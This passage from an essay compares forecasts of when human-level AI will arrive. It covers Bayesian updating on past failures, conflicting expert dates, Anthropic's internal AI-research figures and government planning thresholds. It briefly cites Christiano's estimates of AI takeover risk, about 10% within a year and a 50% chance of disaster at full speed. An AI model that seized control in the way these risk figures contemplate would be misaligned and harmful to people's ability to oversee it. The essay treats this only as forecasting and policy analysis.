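| 3 times as likely | 65% | 2037 |
| 10 times as likely | 86% | 2034 |

Even a ratio of 1.6 would cancel the whole effect of waiting, but nobody has measured the ratio. Success in mathematics may also be a poor guide to success in most professions, which involve handling objects or dealing with people. Sarma and colleagues note that a system ahead of people in 80% of fields could be very close to AGI or very far from it, depending on the other 20%. Even within programming, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* concedes that it is unclear what time horizon an Automated Coder would need, or whether any finite length would be enough.

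A ratio of two or three seems defensible, which puts the median in the late 2030s. This method can't produce a much earlier date. Even a forecaster who was certain that human-level AI would arrive by 2040, but had no idea when, would have a median of 2033. A median of 2027 or 2030 requires evidence about the next few years specifically.

### The dates on offer in late 2026

Several forecasters think they now have such evidence.

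| Forecaster | Event | Date or probability |
|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | AI research fully automated | Slightly more likely than not in 2027 |
| Christiano | AI much better than people at almost everything | About a third by November 2027 |
| Legg | Minimal AGI | 65% before 2028 |
| Hassabis | AGI | Late 2028 to late 2029 |
| Patel | AI as good as the best experts in every field | By 2030 |
| Metaculus | General AI, including assembling a model car | Median of November 2030 |
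| Erdil | Full automation | Median of 2040 |
| AI researchers in 2023 | Machines better and cheaper at every task | Median of 2047 |
| LEAP experts | AGI without physical work | Median of 2050, if before 2100 |

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel used to be fairly cautious. The Limitless Podcast describes him as giving AGI a 60% chance by 2040, and earlier in 2026 he would have said superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. In November, he wrote in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (Patel, 2026) that AI would match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030. His new target is at least as hard as the old one, so he changed his mind because of evidence, not because he loosened the definition.

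Some of that evidence is about how much AI companies use their own models. Anthropic reported that Claude "leads" more than 26% of its AI research and development, up from under 1% in February. At OpenAI, the researchers who used AI most went from using about $1,000 of it a day to more than $7,000 over the summer. These figures show how much the companies rely on AI, but a researcher could spend seven times as much and get only a little more done.

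Patel argues mainly from mathematics. AI has been best at well-posed problems that can be solved by persistence and by combining known ideas, and he thinks AI research consists mostly of such problems. A company wants to know whether a training method works and doesn't much care about the theory. The philosopher Toby Ord objects that there is very little evidence of AI asking powerful questions or finding new fields of mathematics. Patel replies that AI solved a Millennium problem without doing either.

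That is a good reply, but the comparison has a weak point. Testing a training method at full scale takes a great deal of computing power, unlike checking a proof, and AI can't get more computing power by thinking harder.

Some of Patel's critics are arguing about a different question. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026), Patel says that a system like GPT-6 cannot automate all white-collar work, because current models lack basic learning abilities. A reader who sees no sign of AI taking over their office therefore agrees with him about today's models, and disagrees only if they doubt that automated research would soon fix the problem.

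Paul Christiano runs the Alignment Research Center, a safety organisation, and recently joined OpenAI's board. He told Patel (2026), in *Paul Christiano*, that there was perhaps a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year if development did not slow. The interview's headline accurately says we "could be" 12 months away, but on his figures superintelligence is twice as likely not to arrive in that time. He also said the risk of AI taking over within the year was "more like a 10% risk than a 1% risk".

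The *AI 2027* team gives a 35 to 65% chance to a similar event, the automation of all white-collar work, over a similar period, so Christiano and the team barely disagree. The warning is a little more credible because he is asking companies, including the one whose board he sits on, to stop profitable work.

Most of the 13-year gap between the forecasts of Ege Erdil, now at Google DeepMind, and Daniel Kokotajlo comes from different definitions. Kokotajlo's 2027 date is for the automation of AI research alone, while Erdil's 2040 date is for full automation. In Patel (2026), *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, they also estimate the probability of the same event, an explosive speed-up in AI progress within about three years. Erdil gives it 10 to 20% and Kokotajlo more than 50%.

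Kokotajlo and Erdil both accept that AI will help to improve AI. They disagree about whether better AI can keep finding much more efficient ways to use a fixed stock of chips and data, so that ten years of progress fits into something like six months. Kokotajlo thinks it probably can, and that weaknesses such as the need for huge amounts of data would then "melt away relatively quickly". Erdil thinks nobody has shown that the process would run for long before stalling.

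If we take Erdil's probability of an explosion within the three years as 15% and Kokotajlo's as 50%, three years without one will favour Erdil by about 1.7 to 1, while an explosion in that time will favour Kokotajlo by more than 3 to 1.

Erdil's and Kokotajlo's forecasts for 2027 may be too similar to show by then which of them is right. Erdil expects AI that can beat any game on the Steam store and control robots that fold laundry at roughly human speed. Kokotajlo presumably expects at least as much. A more useful test would be whether progress keeps accelerating at a company whose computing power is no longer growing quickly.

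The early dates share much of their evidence, so their agreement should count for less than agreement among independent forecasts. Mowshowitz describes the November forecasts from Christiano and the AI Futures Project as reactions to METR's report on Anthropic, and Patel cites the same report. Patel also worked on his essay with Thomas Larsen, a co-author of *AI 2027*. The statistician Olle Häggström was already expecting AI sooner, and he writes in *Timelines are getting crazy short* (2026) that Christiano's interview pushed him further.

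Several of the earliest dates depend on a single study, in which METR concluded that growth in training compute did not explain Anthropic's acceleration. 凤凰网's *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026) notes that the public version of the study leaves out the evidence for this. If that conclusion is wrong, all of those dates will be too early.

### Do the failures since 1957 count?

There are strong reasons to give any date little weight. Nobody has a track record of predicting human-level AI, and skill on short-range questions may not carry over to it. Sarma and colleagues see no empirical basis for deciding how much to trust AI researchers compared with trained forecasters. They also take seriously the possibility that researchers in the field don't yet agree on what counts as evidence. People have been predicting dates that turned out to be wrong since Simon and Newell's speech in 1957.

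Those failures matter less than they seem to, because they are a reason to ignore new predictions but not evidence that human-level AI won't arrive soon. Suppose a reader gives it a 20% chance of arriving within ten years, and then an expert announces that it will. If experts always say this, the announcement gives the reader no new information, and the estimate should stay at 20%. It shouldn't fall to 5% because earlier experts were wrong.

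Experts haven't always predicted human-level AI within ten years. The surveys of 1972 and 2016 both gave estimates of more than forty years, so the recent move towards earlier dates is more informative than it would be if the predictions had always been that short. Since 2021, most of the big errors in forecasts about hard benchmarks and mathematics have come from expecting slower progress than actually occurred.

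The old failures count most against new forecasts that repeat the same reasoning. Simon saw a program prove theorems and concluded that machines would soon handle everything else. Patel also starts from theorem proving, but he extends his argument first to AI research and gives a specific reason why the two are alike. His later step, from AI research to every other field, looks more like Simon's and deserves more suspicion.

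Dates may also deserve some weight. Forecasts of computing power have a decent record, including Moravec's forecast of cheap computers and Cotra's of the largest training run. Sarma and colleagues rate trends in computing and investment as highly robust signals, but specific dates as poor ones. They also rate the general shift towards earlier dates highly, because surveys, markets and models all show it. That rating seems generous, since the people behind all three were watching the same chatbots improve.

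The best reason to give dates some weight is that nobody can avoid having a view, since refusing to forecast usually amounts to forecasting that nothing will change. If a government needs five years to build a laboratory for testing dangerous models and decides not to start, it is betting that it won't need one before 2032. The 2012–13 survey gives a 14% chance of high-level machine intelligence by then, if updated only for the years that have passed without it. Also updating for fast progress, with a ratio of three, raises the chance to 23%.

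### Planning for a range of dates

Sarma and colleagues advise governments to prepare for a range of dates rather than keep asking when AGI will arrive. Defence planners already do this. They work out what they would do in a war over Taiwan without first agreeing on how likely one is.

Some preparations are worth making whatever the date, such as hiring technical experts and learning to test AI systems. For the rest, the RAND team ties the timing to different kinds of evidence, except for research support, which should continue regardless. Security measures should follow what models can do in the laboratory, because a model that can help design a pathogen is dangerous before anyone sells it. Help for workers can follow visible changes in jobs and wages, though governments need to set up the programmes beforehand.

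The team also wants governments to name events that would make them rethink their plans. It suggests two: AI completing several-week software projects on its own, and AI substantially automating more than half of AI research.

Neither threshold has clearly been met, but both could be soon. The 80% time horizon was about three hours in May. If it keeps doubling every four months, it will reach two working weeks around the end of 2027. Anthropic's figure of 26% for research led by Claude is about halfway to the other threshold, although research that Claude leads may not count as "substantially automated". Sarma and colleagues warn that yearly reviews would be too slow if AI advances quickly, and these figures support that warning.

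They stop short of recommending automatic responses. AI has already passed professional exams and outgrown benchmarks that were meant to last for years, but no single result changed policy much. People argue about what a threshold means as soon as a model crosses it. Avoiding automatic responses is therefore realistic, but a government that has promised only to reconsider its policy can always decide to do nothing.

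Following this advice still requires an estimate of when AGI will arrive. Preparing for early AI costs money and can do harm, for example through rules that only large companies can afford to follow. How much expense and harm to accept depends on whether the chance of AGI by 2030 is 5% or 50%. Sarma and colleagues also accept that if AGI is one to four years away, much of the preparation they recommend may come too late. Mowshowitz says a good plan must be achievable if AI arrives in 2027 and must still work if it takes longer.

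### Forecasts that change what they predict

A forecast about AI can influence AI's development. The best-known precedent is Moore's law, which began as Gordon Moore's description of a trend in computer chips. The industry then used it as a schedule, and Moore later called it "more or less a self-fulfilling prophecy", because any company that fell behind would lose to its rivals. Moravec's hardware dates may have come true partly because chipmakers were working to keep the trend going.

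Early dates for AI could work in the same way, by attracting money and talent. They could also lead people to prevent what was predicted. Christiano wants companies to pause work on better algorithms until they can keep the results secure. "They should stop that right now," he says in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%* (Constantin, 2026). Lifland and colleagues used their November forecast to call for a pause across the industry. Kokotajlo had testified to a US Senate subcommittee in September, according to the AI Futures Project.

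Most of these forecasts are therefore conditional on nobody deliberately slowing down. Leaving out that condition creates false disagreements. Suppose Christiano is right that, without a slowdown, there is a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year, and suppose there is a 30% chance of a pause long enough to rule it out. The overall chance is then about 23%. Someone who forecasts 23% and someone who forecasts 33% could agree completely about the technology.

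The condition also makes the forecasts harder to score. If companies pause and the predicted AI doesn't arrive in 2027, the forecasters will have been neither right nor wrong. But if development slows only a little, they can blame the slowdown for a wrong forecast. Forecasters can prevent this by writing down in advance what would count as a slowdown, such as a halt of at least three months at the leading companies.

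Conditional forecasts are more useful to a government than unconditional ones. As Sarma and colleagues point out, knowing that an event has a 20% chance doesn't show whether any particular action would change it. Christiano's forecasts are partly conditional. His estimate of roughly 10% for a takeover assumes some precautions, and he says the risk would be significantly higher if developers moved at full speed without them. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, summarises Christiano's view as a 50% chance of disaster if developers press ahead as fast as possible, with no deadline attached. The two figures cover different periods, so the difference between them doesn't measure the effect of caution. To measure it, Christiano would have to give the chance of a takeover by the same date with and without a pause.
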